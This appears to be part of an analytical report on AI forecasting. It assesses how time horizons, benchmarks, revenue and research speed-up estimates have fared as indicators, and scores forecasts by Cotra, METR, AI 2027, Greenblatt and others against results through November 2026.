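The writer Ramez Naam uses the companies' records to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam converted models' ECI scores into METR time horizons and compared these with task lengths measured inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times Google's. Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

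The internal horizons behind these ratios are very short. Naam's method gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model of any company on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, so OpenAI's 80% horizon must have been about 12 minutes and Google's about nine. The ratio of 133 is much larger than 33 because it compares OpenAI's agents with the best model from any company, so 33 is the fairer figure.

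The records that OpenAI updated on 18 November support Naam's main point that real work is much harder for agents than tests suggest. Udinmwen reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Google's report that people steered or contributed to most code changes is consistent with this, though it gives no task lengths.

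The ratio also depends heavily on the chosen success rate. A curve like METR's, drawn through 80% success at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours, crosses 50% at a little over two hours. In its November tests, METR credited GPT-6 Astra with tasks of about a working week, or 40 hours. If that is its 50% horizon, the gap at 50% is somewhat under twentyfold. That is still very large, but OpenAI's agents look far more useful with a horizon of two hours than with one of 12 minutes.

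Naam lists three objections from critics in an addendum, one of which is that the ECI may not be the right measure to convert. The conversion does add error, but probably not enough to explain the 33-fold gap. In recent years, the time horizon has doubled with roughly every five-point rise in the ECI, so the error would have to be about 25 points, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

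A lead at Anthropic can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, since these compare each company's models with their own benchmark scores. But Anthropic may be far ahead, which is a good reason not to apply OpenAI's and Google's figures to its agents, as they might do much better on real work. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May, although another Claude judged the results and the figure isn't tied to a task length.

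The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. METR gives models tasks that people can complete. Real requests sometimes depend on a missing file, a broken machine or an idea that doesn't work, so no agent could complete them. A few such requests shorten an 80% horizon a lot, because the agent has to succeed more often on everything else to reach 80% overall. The table shows the effect on a model whose success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did in METR's tests.

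| Share of requests that are impossible | Success needed on the rest to reach 80% overall | How much shorter the 80% horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | No change |
| 5% | 84% | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 89% | 2.3 times |
| 15% | 94% | 5.4 times |
| 20% | 100% | No task is short enough |

If 10% of requests were impossible, this would explain only a small part of a 33-fold gap, but if 15% were, the gap would shrink to about sixfold. Two other differences would also make OpenAI's measured horizons shorter than METR's. OpenAI's researchers know their own code, so they would finish many tasks faster than the newcomers whose times METR uses. They also give agents harder and vaguer work as the agents improve, which would slow the growth of the measured horizon even if the agents kept improving at the same rate.

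Naam's argument is therefore a convincing warning against reading a week-long time horizon as a week of independent research, but it is weaker as evidence against an acceleration. Suppose a researcher needs 15 minutes to give an agent a three-hour task and check the result, and has to do the whole task themselves whenever the agent fails. With a 46% success rate, the average task takes the researcher just under 1.9 hours instead of three. This kind of work would go 1.6 times as fast, even though the agent would be far too unreliable to do the job alone.

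## How have forecasts built on each indicator fared?

Comparing a written forecast with what happened tests the indicator it was based on. Forecasters can misjudge where an indicator is heading, like those who expected time horizons to keep doubling every seven months. They can also predict the indicator correctly but be wrong about AI because the indicator doesn't lead to the outcome they care about. For example, longer time horizons won't let AI replace researchers if METR's tasks leave out most of what researchers do.

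| Forecast | Indicator | Prediction | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's "biological anchors", 2020 | Training compute | Even odds of transformative AI by about 2050 | Too early to score |
| METR's trend, March 2025 | Time horizon | Doubling every seven months, or about seven hours by now | About a working week, on new tasks |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Compute and an assumed research speed-up | Superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Early predictions came true at 65% to 75% of the expected pace |
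| Cotra, January 2026 | Time horizon and revenue | 24 hours and $110 billion by December | Horizon passed, revenue close or passed |
| Greenblatt, for 2026 | Engineers' productivity | AI speeds up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times | Perhaps 1.7 times at Anthropic |
| Most forecasters, 2025 | Past growth | No large effect on output or jobs yet | Correct |

### Compute and the human brain

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated when a company could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, defined as AI with an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so Cotra used reference points from biology. These ranged from the roughly 10²⁴ operations a human brain performs between birth and adulthood to the roughly 10⁴¹ that all nervous systems have performed over evolution. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between, based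 on how much training a neural network comparable to the brain might need.

The report then projected spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion, roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Cotra also expected computing power per dollar to rise by 32% a year, but it has risen by 49%. The projection for algorithms was much further off. Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, which would reduce it three- to sixfold over five years. Recent estimates suggest a threefold gain each year, which would reduce it 243-fold over the same period.

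In August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Cotra moved the median earlier, to about 2040. This was partly because AI that could automate research now seemed enough to cause a transformation and might be easier to train than the report had assumed.

Yudkowsky published a more basic objection in 2021. He argued that the brain's use of computing power is a poor guide to how much a machine would need, because the two work so differently. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had used the brain's computing power to predict that machines would match the brain by about 2010. The largest known training runs have since exceeded Cotra's lowest anchor several hundredfold without producing AI that can do everything people do. This doesn't refute the report, which gave that anchor little weight. But the anchors were 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the forecast date depended mostly on how Cotra weighted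 them, and better data on chips couldn't have settled the weighting.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

In March 2025, the best model METR had tested had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. Over the next twenty months, doubling every seven months would have raised that to about seven hours, and doubling every four months would have raised it to 32 hours. In November, METR measured a horizon of about a working week, which is much closer to the four-month projection, although the new tasks make the comparison imperfect.

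The faster trend was hard to recognise at the time. Greenblatt had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached little more than two. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days that year, against 210 historically, and concluded that progress was only a little faster than before. A few months later, Greenblatt extrapolated that horizons would be 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Models reached three hours at 80% in April, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

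Todd's own forecasts from early 2025 were mostly too slow, and he gives two reasons. He often forecast a pace halfway between the older trend and the faster one since 2024, because it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. He also misread benchmark scores near zero, where a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Todd could correct both misreadings without changing indicators.

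Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how quickly such corrections can overshoot. Her January forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence gave a median of 24 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In March, after Claude Opus 4.6's result, Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) raised the guess to over 100 hours by December. If the week-long tasks in METR's November update correspond to a 40-hour horizon, the January median was low, though the result fell within the forecast's stated range, and the March guess now looks too high.

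The revenue forecast will probably prove low as well. Cotra expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to earn a combined $110 billion a year by December. According to figures Todd cites, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion by July. A year earlier, Cotra predicted $17 billion for December 2025, but the total was $30.5 billion. A baseline figure that was too low may explain part of that miss.

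The worst errors were in mathematics. Cotra predicted that by the end of 2026 AI probably still couldn't write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. By then OpenAI's models had settled the exponent of matrix multiplication. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize list by the end of 2027. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, and their median date was about 2054. AI solved such a problem in September 2026, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

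FrontierMath was a good indicator of whether models could solve open math problems, but Todd didn't trust it. He reasonably but wrongly expected models that could solve the benchmark's hard problems, whose answers were already known, to struggle with problems nobody had solved. He also underestimated progress on the benchmark itself. He forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

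With software, forecasts may have erred in the opposite direction. In late 2025 Greenblatt guessed that a model's time horizon on engineering work inside an AI company was about half its horizon on METR's tasks. By that ratio, the horizon on company work would now be around 20 hours. The success rates OpenAI published in November imply a horizon of little more than two hours for its agents on research tasks without human help. The two kinds of work differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that METR's horizon rose faster than forecasters expected, while the ability they used it to predict rose more slowly.

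### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development. In its scenario, rising compute would produce better models, which would speed up research, and an AI that had fully automated coding would lead to superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, which many readers missed.

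In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. They later raised that figure to 75%. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% to 84%.

AI 2027 forecast that models would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best scored 74.5%. Compute was mostly on schedule, although Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that anyone had yet done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of forecast, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. Todd notes that by September 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion, compared with the $38 billion AI 2027 had forecast for its leading company.

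AI's contribution to research was behind the scenario's schedule in February, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how large it had been in early 2025. Nine months later, their group concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that it was five months ahead. Some of that change reflects real progress during 2026, but an indicator that shifts this much in nine months, with one redacted report as the main evidence, is a weak basis for grading forecasts.

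### Forecasts of the research speed-up

Greenblatt forecast that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, working from engineers' productivity in several steps. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) sets out these steps for April. By then, AI tools were as valuable to engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic as working 1.6 times as fast. But engineering is only part of research labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. After adjusting for these factors, the overall speed-up was 1.15 or 1.2 times.

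In late 2025, Greenblatt predicted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that engineers would work at 1.75 times their normal speed by the end of 2026. Greenblatt also estimated that even a tenfold increase in engineering speed might make overall progress only about 70% faster. The AI Futures Project infers from METR's report that AI has already sped up Anthropic's progress by about 70%. Either Anthropic's engineers had become roughly ten times as fast, a step in Greenblatt's reasoning was wrong, or the estimate for Anthropic is too high.

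Cotra accepts something like the first explanation, and estimates that doubling overall progress takes four to nine times as much effective labour, and perhaps ten times by now, because people find the easy ideas first. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported a twelvefold gain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds this implausible, because even a sevenfold gain would mean that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would have given up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to avoid going back to an older model. Tadepalli calculates that those answers imply researchers working only 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. On that evidence, Greenblatt's forecast was slightly too high for OpenAI, while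 on METR's evidence it was far too low for Anthropic. Asking staff what they would give up seems better than asking them for a multiple, so I would not yet count the forecast as a failure across the industry.

Forecasts of the share of code that AI writes have a clearer record, but the indicator is less useful. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic itself took about 18 months to reach that share. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. But even predicting the date exactly would have taught a forecaster little about takeoff, since Google DeepMind reached a high share of AI-written code without any measured acceleration.

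### Forecasts of slow change

Forecasters who expected the economy to look normal in 2026 were right. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and neither output nor employment has changed much. AI adoption was a little faster than expected. Most members of a forecasting panel that Todd joined thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached that figure by the summer.

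The correct forecast that growth would stay normal is weak evidence for the sceptics, because people on all sides made it. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated within the year, but still thought that most likely "nothing too crazy" would happen. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth right up to a catastrophe. Fast growth could refute Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will transform the economy over decades, but a few normal years can't confirm it.

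### What moved forecasters in 2026

Opinions about when powerful AI would arrive changed more often than the indicators did. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) recounts that reasoning models led many people to expect powerful AI sooner in early 2025, but by the second half of the year they expected it later than before. The Epoch Capabilities Index stayed on its faster trend throughout. GPT-5 was also on that trend, although the public considered it a flop.

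By July 2026 opinion had reversed again. Wiblin's review for 80,000 Hours, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), begins with revenue, time horizons and the jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview. Wiblin is cautious about all three. On time horizons, for example, staff who know a codebase well might need only a tenth of the time METR's testers took on some tasks.

The revenue figures needed the most caution. Anthropic's revenue had been growing at 8,400% a year, which Wiblin noted would take it past the present size of the world economy in early 2028. At that pace, its annualized revenue would have risen from $47 billion in May to about $300 billion by the end of October, but it reached only $81 billion. Revenue had been the indicator that nearly everyone underestimated, yet extrapolating from its spring growth would have overestimated it by a factor of almost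 four.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts three times. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) hardly changed the dates but relied less on time horizons. They couldn't say what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added revenue and their preferred indicator, how much AI speeds up programmers.

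The November revision was much larger. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for it. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had previously given a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

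They checked this with several simple methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its ability to choose promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much research it had automated gave late 2027, and its staff's estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Much of the evidence comes from the same company, so the agreement between these dates is weaker support than it would be if the sources were independent. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's result, and later dates when they also required a smaller speed-up in May.

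In August, even Kokotajlo's version of that model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. Such a surprising result could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. If an assessment like METR's would report such a speed-up 80% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the report should raise the probability from 4% to only 25%. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model had been wrong, though they weren't confident about why. They may be right, since the model's record is too short to justify much trust in it, but most of their revision depends on the decision to trust METR over the model.

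In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks many people were belatedly accepting what the companies had been saying for months. He agrees with the direction in which their views moved, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the default.

### Why other forecasters still say mid-century

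The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates. Assuming AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert's date for this was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

The forecasts differ partly because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's report. The milestone is also far broader than automating AI research, and the word "every" means that one hard-to-automate occupation could delay it for years. But AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks would come close to meeting it, and the AI Futures Project thinks such AI might exist before 2028, so the two groups still disagree by about two decades.

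METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that its eight experts and ten superforecasters nearly agreed on the chance of a threefold acceleration if AI could outperform people on month-long research projects, but disagreed widely about its effects. The median superforecaster put each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling within a year, below 0.5%, while the median expert put each above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed the acceleration had already happened.

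So better measurements of AI research won't settle the argument by themselves. Tadepalli makes the same point about the November revisions. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, so it adds nothing new on whether progress in other fields depends on data that is slow to gather. If it does, the AI Futures Project could predict the research speed-up perfectly and still forecast everything else decades too early.

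### How much the record can prove

Few of the most important forecasts have resolved. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 resolve on 31 December. Anthropic predicted in March 2025 that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt, who gave this about a 6% chance, proposed counting it as false if AI clearly couldn't automate AI research and most remote office work by July 2027. The takeoff in *AI 2027* and the November forecasts can't be judged for another year. The forecasts with mid-century dates will take much longer to resolve, although they would gain early support if a superhuman AI researcher failed to transform other work.

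The successes so far are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. If ten useless, independent indicators each had an even chance of looking right in any year, there would be a 74% chance that at least one looked right three years running. Real indicators aren't independent. Time horizons, benchmark scores and revenue all rose faster than expected after companies learned to train reasoning models and coding agents, so successful forecasts based on any of them were largely right about the same event. None of these indicators has yet been tested in a slowdown or a confirmed takeoff.
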